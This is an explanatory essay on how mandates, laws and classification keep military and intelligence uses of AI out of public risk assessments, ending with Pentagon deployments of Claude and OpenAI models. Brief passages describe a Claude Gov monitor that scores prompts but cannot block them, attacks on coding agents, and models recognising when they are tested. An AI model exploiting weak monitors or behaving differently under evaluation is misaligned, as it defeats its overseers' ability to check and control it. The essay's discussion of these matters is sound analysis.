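# Selective silence in public AI risk literature and the biases it creates

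## What selective silence means and how it can be recognised

Public writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers some uses of the technology much more fully than others. For example, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a long case study on AI and computer security. The panel's forty experts describe an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. In their summary, the experts write that "criminals and bad actors" already use AI in cyberattacks. They do not assess military uses of AI because the UN General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters. Policymakers therefore cannot learn from the report whether armed forces also use AI to find such flaws.

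Assessments of this kind make up a good part of what legislators, journalists and voters can read on the subject. The rest comes largely from think tanks, AI companies' safety policies, and threat reports, in which a company or agency publicly describes hostile activity it has detected. Readers use this material to build threat models, which are accounts of who might do harm, by what means, to whom and how likely it is. A hospital might list criminals who lock up patient records for ransom in its threat model, and rate them well above a foreign army. If a class of attacker rarely appears in the published material, it will rarely appear in readers' threat models either, however active it is.

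Selective silence is a pattern of leaving something out of public analysis when the author knows, or could know, about it. A single omission in one study is not enough to show a pattern. Selective silence does not require a plot or even a decision, so it is easy to fall into and hard to prove.

### Silence, ignorance and declared limits

*Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) named the study of how people come not to know things. In its opening chapter, the historian of science Robert Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance: a native state that inquiry has not yet reached, a selective choice to study some things and not others, and a deliberate strategy. Much of what AI researchers do not know is of the first kind. For instance, the UN panel cannot yet tell whether AI's gains in single tasks will add up to faster economic growth, and nobody is hiding the answer. Selective silence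 covers the second and third kinds.

The choices behind selective silence are less obvious. Proctor gives an example from Schiebinger's research on colonial botany. European ships brought home the potato, and quinine for malaria, but not the knowledge of the peacock flower, a plant that could cause abortion and that the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian had already described in print. European governments of the time wanted larger populations. Proctor allows that nobody may have decided to suppress the knowledge; the people who could have brought it home had no use for it.

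In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) explain how a lack of interest can become systematic. They define undone science as research that funders and scientists leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. They argue that elites set the agenda for public and private funders, so expensive research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of the privileged. They call this only a tendency because elites disagree, funders differ, and some work needs no outside money. On this view, a scholar who never writes about missiles because they bore her is merely uninterested. But when a whole field avoids a subject that its funders would dislike, and its members have the means to study it, boredom no longer adequately explains the silence.

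Some research is missing because nobody could do it. Frickel and colleagues describe a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes of North America, in which critics of the regulators argued that no laboratory could ever test the many thousands of substances one at a time. Anyone who suspects silence about secret uses of AI has to rule out the possibility that no outsider could have done the research.

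An author who openly states what a work leaves out has not kept silent about it. The UN panel states in its report that it does not cover military AI, and the United Nations repeats this in its public questions and answers about the panel. The UN also addresses military AI elsewhere. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed that year to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. SIPRI found that many of these conversations were still exploratory.

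However, readers may not learn of a declared limit. The United Nations (2026) announced the panel's work as a scientific assessment of "AI opportunities, risks and impacts", and a journalist who repeats that phrase without the limit will give readers a list of AI's dangers that omits military uses. The panel would not be to blame, but the readers' threat model would have the same gap as if the panel had not declared the limit.

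### Omission by topic, by actor and by detail

An omission by topic leaves out a use altogether. Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an undated opinion essay, makes this charge against the field of AI ethics. The essayist, an AI researcher, complains that people in the field worry about deceptive chatbots and inaccurate medical diagnoses but make "essentially no mention" of war. The essay offers examples but no count, and its own evidence supports only a narrower charge. Its account of Lavender, a system with which Israeli forces marked suspected militants in Gaza, quotes an officer who spoke to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. So military AI does have a public literature, and at most the topic is missing from the literature the essayist has in view. A claim of omission by topic should therefore always specify which literature omits it.

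In an omission by actor, authors discuss a use of AI freely, but only when rivals or criminals are behind it. The same essayist observes that the "bad actors" of AI ethics, whom nobody describes in detail, clearly do not include the US Department of Defense, even though the essayist estimates that it spends more on AI weapons than anyone else. These omissions are easy to overlook because a search for the topic returns many results. Someone who counted mentions of cyberattacks in the UN panel's report would find many, and would notice something odd only after sorting them by attacker.

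An author can also admit the use but withhold the evidence, which is omission by detail. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) gives an extreme example from nuclear history. In 1979 the US Department of Energy released a one-sentence statement that, in hydrogen bombs, radiation from a fission explosive can compress and ignite a separate store of fuel, and noted that any elaboration would be classified. Readers then knew that the mechanism existed but could not check how it worked. The AI equivalent would be a ministry that confirms its analysts use a chatbot but declines to say what they use it for or how often it misleads them. Readers could then include the actor and the means in a threat model, but they would have to guess the likelihood.

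### Where a use drops out

Suppose an intelligence service uses a language model, an AI system that writes text and computer code, to find a way into a foreign telephone company's network. Information about this use has to pass through six stages before a legislator in another country can consider it.

1. **The use happens.** If a law or a company's rules stopped the service at this point, there would be nothing to report and no silence.
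2. **Someone outside notices.** Secrecy does its first work here. The service hides its tracks, and if it runs the model on a classified network, few outsiders can watch. The telephone company may never find the intruder.
3. **Someone analyses it.** Mandates and money matter most at this stage. An official body whose founders excluded intelligence matters will not take up the case, and a security firm studies what its customers pay it to study.
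4. **Someone permits publication.** An analyst with a security clearance needs the government's consent. Others may hold back because the account would teach readers how to repeat the attack. The name for that danger is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.
5. **Someone publishes it.** Permission is not yet a decision. A firm may prefer not to embarrass a government that buys from it, or may fear for its own name if its product turns out to have been the tool.
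6. **Others cite it.** A finding that appears once, in a specialist's blog, and that no later author picks up will hardly reach the legislator.

The reporting probability of a given kind of event is the chance that it ends up in a public report. This probability may not be the same for an event involving a criminal gang as for one involving an allied state. Where it differs, the cases that readers see differ systematically from the cases that exist, and statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Readers cannot tell from an absence alone at which stage a case was lost, for example whether no one noticed it or a nervous publisher dropped it.

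Researchers can also stay silent without being ordered to. Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work they would not do because it was taboo or politically sensitive. Formal bans accounted for some of this, but more often the researchers had learned unwritten rules by watching a colleague get into trouble. Some had quietly changed their plans, including one who worked on mice and flies instead of primates to avoid attracting violent campaigners. Kempner's team chose the fields to capture the range of such experiences, not their frequency, so the interviews show that self-censorship happens but not how common it is. They also show pressure coming from activists, so governments and firms are not the only possible causes of silence.

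### How classification works, and how records get out

Classification, the legal restriction of government information to people cleared to see it, can act at several of these stages. Galison, a historian of physics, describes the instructions in a 1999 US Defense Department handbook. An official first asks whether the government owns, produced or controls the information and whether it falls in a listed field such as weapons or codes, then whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security. Expected "damage" makes a document Confidential, "serious damage" Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" Top Secret.

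A classification label spreads to later documents, because any document that refers to classified material takes the highest label among its sources. In 2001 only 4,132 American officials could classify new information, and they made 260,678 such decisions. There were 32,760,209 derivative decisions in the same year, about 126 for each original one. One judgement about one programme can therefore keep much later analysis out of public view. Galison estimated that the classified world was five to ten times the size of the open literature that reaches libraries. He concedes that the figure is rough. It rests on assumptions such as ten pages per decision, it is about 25 years old, and page counts don't measure how much of the secret material is duplicate or trivial.

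Galison calls classification an "antiepistemology" because epistemology asks how people gain knowledge, while classification is the craft of stopping its transmission. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear scientists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on fission. Galison credits their ban with leaving German physicists to struggle with heavy water when graphite would have worked far better. Proctor defends some silence as "virtuous ignorance". For example, archaeologists don't reveal the location of some digs because looters could use the information.

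Secrecy has also done concrete harm. Proctor reports that the US military knew of magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which were useful for finding submarines, and kept them secret until the 1950s. The stripes later became important evidence for continental drift, and he thinks geologists could have accepted the theory years sooner. Galison cites the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft programme, which secrecy had shielded from criticism and on which the government lost about $2.7 billion.

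Freedom-of-information laws work against selective silence. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency may refuse on listed grounds, such as proper classification and trade secrets, or release a document with passages redacted. The Act gives no right to demand a private company's own files. Requesters also have to know enough to describe the records they want, so outsiders do not request records of a programme they have never heard of.

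A black bar on a released page shows that something was withheld, and an essay in the magazine *The Believer* describes how such marks make readers curious and sceptical. News stories based on the page can leave out any sign of the gap. In *Redaction as Symptom*, a writer who worked through redacted files on the US war on terror recalls, "What we didn't know formed no part of our reporting." The team took a few facts from the files for short news stories and left out the redactions.

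### Testing for silence

Reading a source more closely will not usually reveal what its author left out. The tobacco industry is the best-documented example. From 1954 into the 1990s, cigarette makers channelled $450 million through the Council for Tobacco Research, which supported more than 7,000 papers. Much of this research was sound work on viruses, genetics and biochemistry. As Galison and Proctor discuss in *Agnotology in Action*, no single paper reveals the bias, and the council generally let its scientists publish what they liked. The bias lay in the choice of questions, which kept attention on causes of disease other than smoking.

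Two comparisons reveal such a bias. Proctor says that research on second-hand smoke yields a very different result once one separates the industry's studies from everyone else's. A 1998 legal settlement also forced the companies to put millions of internal documents on the internet, some of which describe the council as a "front" and a "shield". Selective silence can be recognised in the same two ways, by comparing a source with an independent one, whose author answers to different customers, funders and officials, or with documents that come out later.

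In a hypothetical case, a security company lists the AI-assisted intrusions it saw in a year. A university laboratory lists 25 over the same period and traces 15 to rival states and ten to allies of the company's home government. If the company's list includes 12 of the 15 and none of the ten, its omissions follow a pattern based on who was responsible. If it had missed five of the 15 and three of the ten, ordinary patchy coverage would be enough to explain the gaps. Scholars of cyber conflict have made this kind of comparison using real threat reports from commercial security firms.

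The pattern alone meets only half of the definition. The company may have no customers in the countries where the allies operate and so no way to have seen the ten intrusions, in which case its analysts did not know about them. Calling the omission silence requires some evidence that they knew or could have known, such as the same malware on a customer's machine or a former employee's account. Later documents are stronger evidence because they can show what an author knew at the time of writing.

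The serious weakness is that the second source is selective too. A laboratory that helps dissidents will see the spyware that governments use against them, but little of the theft that worries banks. People with different aims also disagree about what is missing. Frickel and colleagues report that in the British breast-cancer movement, a marginal group of campaigners saw research into environmental causes as neglected work, while most of the others saw it as a poor use of effort. Released documents are filtered too. Proctor notes that after the tobacco settlement, many companies adopted policies of deleting e-mail to leave fewer records. For government documents, Galison cites an official estimate from 1995 that the Energy Department had 280 million pages of secret nuclear papers, enough to occupy its reviewers for 9,000 years.

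The test can show that an omission exists and put a minimum on its size, but it cannot give the total, because an operation that both authors missed or chose to leave out appears in neither list. Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if their authors had different reasons to keep quiet. Two contractors for the same ministry, for example, could easily leave out the same things.

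## How mandates and laws leave military and intelligence uses out

Governments often decide what a report may cover before anyone starts writing it. They use a scope exclusion, a clause in a mandate or law that places a class of uses outside what experts assess or officials regulate. Most causes of silence leave little evidence, but a scope exclusion is public, and sometimes its drafts are too. The UN panel's restriction to civilian AI is unusually well documented.

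### From draft clause to missing chapter

The UN AI Advisory Body, which the UN secretary-general convened in 2023, proposed the panel. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted autonomous weapons and the use of AI for public security among the developments that pose serious legal and humanitarian problems. Governments took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that dealt only with the non-military domain.

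Diplomats then negotiated the terms of reference for the panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, from June 2025, uses the word "non-military" only to describe the Compact. The panel's task was to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with no further limit. Under that draft, the experts could have argued for a chapter on targeting software, though a government could have answered that the panel came out of the Compact and shared its limits.

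The next revision, which the UN General Assembly circulated on 24 June, made that argument harder to make. The resolution now "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. "Focuses on" was still loose, and it described the resolution, not the experts' work. By 17 July diplomats had removed the ambiguity with a fourth revision, under which the activities of the panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military ...". The General Assembly kept those words in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted on 26 August 2025.

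Within a few weeks, a description of an earlier agreement became a rule about what forty scientists may do. The drafts do not show who asked for the change. It could have come from one insistent government or from a general wish to avoid a dispute.

In the same weeks that diplomats narrowed what the panel's experts could study, they made the experts more independent, which makes it less likely that governments simply wanted a compliant panel. The second revision encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third required it, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. Diplomats also weakened the commitment to review the panel. Under the second revision, the Assembly "shall" review the panel at its 82nd session; from the third revision onwards, it "may" consider whether the terms of reference continue. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the wider review of the Compact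 at that session will take place in 2027. Governments could widen the panel's scope then, but they are not obliged to discuss it.

The limit appears in the resolution's preamble, before the numbered paragraphs that create the panel and set its tasks. Lawyers usually use a preamble to interpret a resolution and look to the numbered paragraphs for its commands, so a bolder panel might have tested how far the limit applied. That would have been risky for a new body, because the General Assembly appoints its members and can change its terms.

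### What the panel excluded and what it merely did not discuss

The panel quotes the clause in section 4.2 of its Preliminary Report, which the United Nations published in July 2026. On that basis, it leaves out military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", an exclusion that the resolution does not spell out.

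This follows from the clause, since a government's germ-weapons programme would normally be military. But the panel had to draw the line itself, and it did so by type of actor. In section 4.1, on gaps in the evidence, the experts discuss chemical and biological misuse by "non-State actors" and write that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents. The report's scope therefore includes a method for making a germ more dangerous if a sect might use it, but not if an army might use the same method.

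The panel does discuss state surveillance and censorship. In the chapter on human rights, the experts write that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. They also cite a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. The mandate does, however, exclude how states conduct war and prepare for it.

The mandate does not account for every gap in the report. The experts write that they chose some of the most pressing opportunities and risks and did not attempt them all. They also had little time. At the UN launch briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, told reporters that the group had written the report in about a month and a half. She added that forty scientists who have to agree will "build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.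 Resolution 79/325 would not fully explain the absence of, say, a civilian intelligence service that drafts its reports with a chatbot, because the clause concerns AI for military purposes and does not mention intelligence, policing or national security.

At the same briefing, Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that "we can no longer say we did not know". Governments that rely on the panel can still say they did not know about military AI. The panel's other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, evidently thinks the subject is relevant, since he named military power among the things that could become a tool of domination if AI continues to advance exponentially and the gap between countries widens.

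Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate series that grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The series is limited to general-purpose AI, which it defines as models that can do many kinds of task. Many autonomous weapons run on narrow software trained for one job, such as recognising vehicles, so they fall outside the scope of the January 2025 edition. That edition did cover the malicious use of general-purpose AI in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological attacks. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

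A frontier language model that helps officers choose targets falls within both limits, because it is general-purpose AI and it is new. Where the series has little on such a use, the writers' choice of topics explains the gap better than the series' scope does, and a critic could fairly ask them for their reasons. A critic of the UN panel would have to complain to the governments that wrote its mandate.

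### Exemptions in law

Legislators have exempted similar uses from regulation, often in broader terms. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

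The exemption's scope depends heavily on the word "exclusively". If an army lends an image-recognition system to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers the police use. A company that sells one product to both soldiers and hospitals must comply with the Act for the hospital sales. The exemption refers to AI *systems*, while the Act places separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose *models*. A developer that sells a model across Europe must therefore document it, but a defence ministry that builds a targeting aid on the model has no duty under the Act to register the aid or report its failures.

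The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence, which has been outside the Council's remit since its founding statute of 1949. The article also says that countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency can therefore skip the convention's procedures for assessing risk, but it must still meet older obligations, such as respecting the right to privacy.

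In the United States, federal agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, under rules that the White House budget office reissued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to compile one, so the public has no equivalent list for the armed forces. The memorandum also does not cover AI inside a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Its 2024 predecessor, issued under the previous administration, made the same exceptions.

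The boundaries differ:

| Text | What it leaves out | What stays in |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 79/325 | AI for military purposes | Civilian uses, including government surveillance |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Mixed uses, for their civilian part |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence; national security if a country so chooses | Other public uses; existing human-rights law |
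| US memorandum M-25-21 | Inventories of defence and intelligence agencies; national security systems | Inventories of civilian agencies |

The agreement among these texts is weak evidence that the exclusion is sound, because governments had a decisive say in all of them and have similar reasons to keep their militaries and intelligence agencies out. The exclusions are stated openly, so they are not selective silence in the strict sense, but they have much the same effect on what the public can learn.

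Regulation produces records, so exempting military AI also reduces the evidence available about it. The UN panel notes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and it counts incident reporting among the ways to learn how AI behaves after release. Exempt systems produce no such reports. Because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, it would have less material on military AI than on medical AI even if governments lifted the limit on its mandate.

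### Why governments wanted the limit

The simplest explanation is that states could not agree on a broader text. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, so no government objected strongly enough to call for a vote. Although no public record shows that a broader text would have failed, other negotiations make that likely.

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were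 open to negotiating one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

The panel might not exist if its creation had depended on similar agreement about weapons. Even civilian AI now divides the Assembly. On 25 November 2026, one of its committees approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), identifies the draft as Russia's and describes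 it as support for the panel and the Dialogue. Russia thus backs a civilian panel and resists binding rules on weapons. These positions are consistent, but they do not show that Russia wrote the 2025 clause.

Sovereignty is another reason for these exclusions. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state alone, so the EU had little room to regulate it in the AI Act. Governments also don't want foreign experts inspecting their war plans. That is a good argument against giving a UN panel access to secrets, but a weaker one against a chapter on military AI, because the panel reads published research and has no access to secrets in any field.

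Bengio's defence of the panel's design suggests a better reason for excluding military uses. He told reporters that scientific truth gets distorted when it mixes with political preferences, and mentioned the wrangling over the summaries of the UN's climate panel. A chapter on targeting software would have given dozens of defence ministries a reason to fight over the text, and those fights could have damaged the chapters on health and jobs too. On this view, the exclusion protects the rest of the report. But it also means that governments made a political choice about which evidence the scientists could examine, before the scientists had begun to separate evidence from politics.

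### What the military track covers

Defenders of the limit can also correctly reply that the UN deals with military AI elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, 79/239, to 24 December 2024, eight months before the Assembly created the panel. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and requested the secretary-general's 2025 report, A/80/78. That report concentrates on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks under the weapons convention. Outside the UN, governments have met since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI.

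The newest part of this track is the informal exchange the UN held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. States and non-governmental organisations took part, and government and academic experts gave presentations. Participants discussed AI that recommends courses of action to commanders, the danger of letting AI into the command of nuclear weapons, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths.

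That meeting is evidence against the claims that the UN ignores military AI or that its forums mention only rogue states and terrorists. Participants discussed a named US system, although the United States, the most powerful member state, did not attend. They reached no consensus on what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and Russia's representative opposed anything binding.

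The problem with the reply is that the two tracks do different kinds of work. On the civilian track, a panel of forty experts serving three-year terms must publish an assessment every year. The panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI, so by its own account the military track has no counterpart. The military track consists of diplomacy. The secretary-general based document A/80/78 on views submitted by member states, and an annex contains submissions from companies, scholars, the Red Cross and others. Governments that contribute to such a report choose which of their own practices to mention. The experts who will meet on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 have to draft an instrument, not measure how well the weapons distinguish soldiers from civilians.

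REAIM and the June exchange could develop further. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the UN discussions as a new forum for international norms, and South Korea's ambassador proposed in June that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly. For now, legislators can get an annual, independent summary of the evidence from the UN on uses of AI such as schooling, but not on military uses such as air strikes.

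### Uses that fall between the tracks

The argument that others address military and intelligence uses is strongest for weapons, which are clearly military, and weaker for uses that are both civilian and military.

A civilian intelligence service might run a language model over millions of intercepted messages to flag possible militants. The service is not military, and the UN panel already writes about government surveillance, so the panel could arguably examine the practice. If the service passes its list to an air force, the analysis becomes a step in targeting, which the panel's mandate arguably excludes. The disarmament office defines its field broadly enough to include counter-terrorism and border security, but most of the June discussion concerned conventional military operations. Either body could take up the case, but neither is required to. European and American law leaves less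 doubt because its exemptions explicitly cover national security or the intelligence agencies.

The UN deals with state hacking in a third track. After years of negotiating over how states should behave in one another's computer networks, governments agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum for this. They discuss norms there but rarely describe their own intrusions. The scientific panel does discuss AI that finds and exploits software flaws, but the military exclusion in its mandate is hard to apply when the attacker is a government. The US National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency does not, yet if either used AI to break into a foreign telephone network, the victim would see much the same intrusion. Read literally, the exclusion would require the panel to find out who employed the hackers before it knew whether it could discuss the attack,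 and that is often the hardest fact to establish.

General-purpose models adapted for war are the most important case, because the panel calls general-purpose systems the main topic of its report. The panel has gathered evidence, relevant to any army, that attacks on widely used coding agents have succeeded up to 84 percent of the time, that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that there is no scientific guarantee an agent will follow instructions. Companies supply some of these models to armed forces, including on classified networks. A planning tool built on such a model could inherit its weaknesses and could also fail in new ways if an enemy feeds it false data.

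Delegates at the military talks can read the panel's report and draw their own conclusions, so the mandate limits them less than its wording suggests. But they can't learn from civilian error rates how often an AI tool invents facts when its operators are tired, its data are out of date and a commander wants an answer in two minutes. Someone would have to test that under military conditions and publish the results. The panel is not allowed to assess such a test even if a researcher runs one, and no body on the military side is responsible for requesting one.

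## Classified deployments and what the public learned of them

The US Department of Defense began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. By early 2026, the department was arranging to run models from several American companies on its classified networks. Outsiders at first had little more than press statements about these deployments. They now know a fair amount, mainly because Anthropic had a dispute with the department and sued it, and because journalists sued for the contracts.

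### The 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Its spokesman said "21st-century threats" called for "21st-century technology". Google said its products would help the department "address defense challenges". The public could not tell from this whether the tools would do routine work, such as booking flights, or help plan air strikes.

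By then, the military had been using Claude since the previous year. Federal appeals judges wrote in April 2026 that the use began "in connection with various military operations". They do not name any of the operations in that passage, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The Intercept published the terms of the contracts fourteen months after the signing, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Its reporters had obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They could receive briefings on missions, threats and plans. In return, they would brief the Pentagon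 on how their models performed, take part in its crisis simulations, and refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

The contracts also schedule exercises in "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with models that do not exist yet. Google was to brief officials, sometimes in classified settings, on how adversaries use AI. If the companies delivered this work, the Pentagon has threat assessments that outsiders cannot compare with the ones the companies publish. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that the private forecasts are worth much. She told The Intercept that such companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and tend to focus on risks that suit the companies.

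Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, reads the contracts as proof that engineers are helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The quoted passages do not quite prove this, because "autonomous systems" could mean supply drones rather than armed ones, and a contract for a prototype does not show that anyone used it. Later amendments expanded the project by adding new products, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

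### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on use and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in e-mails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

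By January 2026 the two sides were arguing in public. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security or label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

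Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the lawsuit revealed technical facts missing from the parties' announcements. Judge Rita Lin set them out in August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026, the usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The commercial version of Claude has software that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. The two restrictions in dispute were therefore only contractual promises. Anthropic could not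 enforce them technically or monitor whether the military kept them.

Most of this account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, who wanted to show that the company could not sabotage a model after handing it over. The government had a strong motive to contradict them and did not, which makes the account more reliable than a press release. But it describes only what the rules allowed, so the policy's permission for offensive cyber operations is not evidence that anyone carried one out with Claude.

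The legal position is split because the Pentagon used two statutes. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under one of them and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also blocked the wider ban, which covered other agencies and defence contractors' private dealings. The government's appeal against her earlier preliminary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

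On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the other statute. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is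 Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

For now the Pentagon is allowed to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Reports from early September that a judge had overturned the designation are out of date. Neither ruling depended on what the military had done with Claude, so the lawsuits left most of that record undisclosed.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day Trump banned Anthropic, and published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) a day later. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) The company listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would run the models in the cloud, under safeguards it controlled, with security-cleared staff "in the loop". It also quoted some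 of the agreement's clauses, which was more than the Pentagon or the four companies had done in 2025.

The contract clauses OpenAI quoted are narrower than its summary of them. The summary rules out any use of the system to direct autonomous weapons. The clause, as quoted, bars the military from using the system to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not prohibit that use where no rule requires human control. OpenAI replied that a cloud service could not power a fully autonomous weapon anyway, because the model would have to run on the weapon itself, and that the contract holds the Pentagon to current law even if the law changes. The quoted text gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for "Department policy" in general, and only the full contract would show whether another clause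 gives one.

After criticism, OpenAI announced on 2 March that it had added a clause barring the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It also said the National Security Agency and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. While reporting *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, The Intercept asked for the contract language but did not get it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told one member of the public, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

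Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because that would deprive the military of help with intelligence in the middle of a war. Carson has an interest in the matter, since he co-founded a political fund that gets some of its money from Anthropic. The Intercept had one too, since it was suing OpenAI over copyright. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, pointed out that only releasing the contract could settle what it contains, however credible these sources are.

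In September the public got part of it. An amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help staff use the system in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, and they may well be one, but the amendment also gives them the job of making the system useful to the people fighting. The government redacted all of another section, headed "System Oversight". This is a pure case of omission by detail, since readers need that section most to test OpenAI's assurances.

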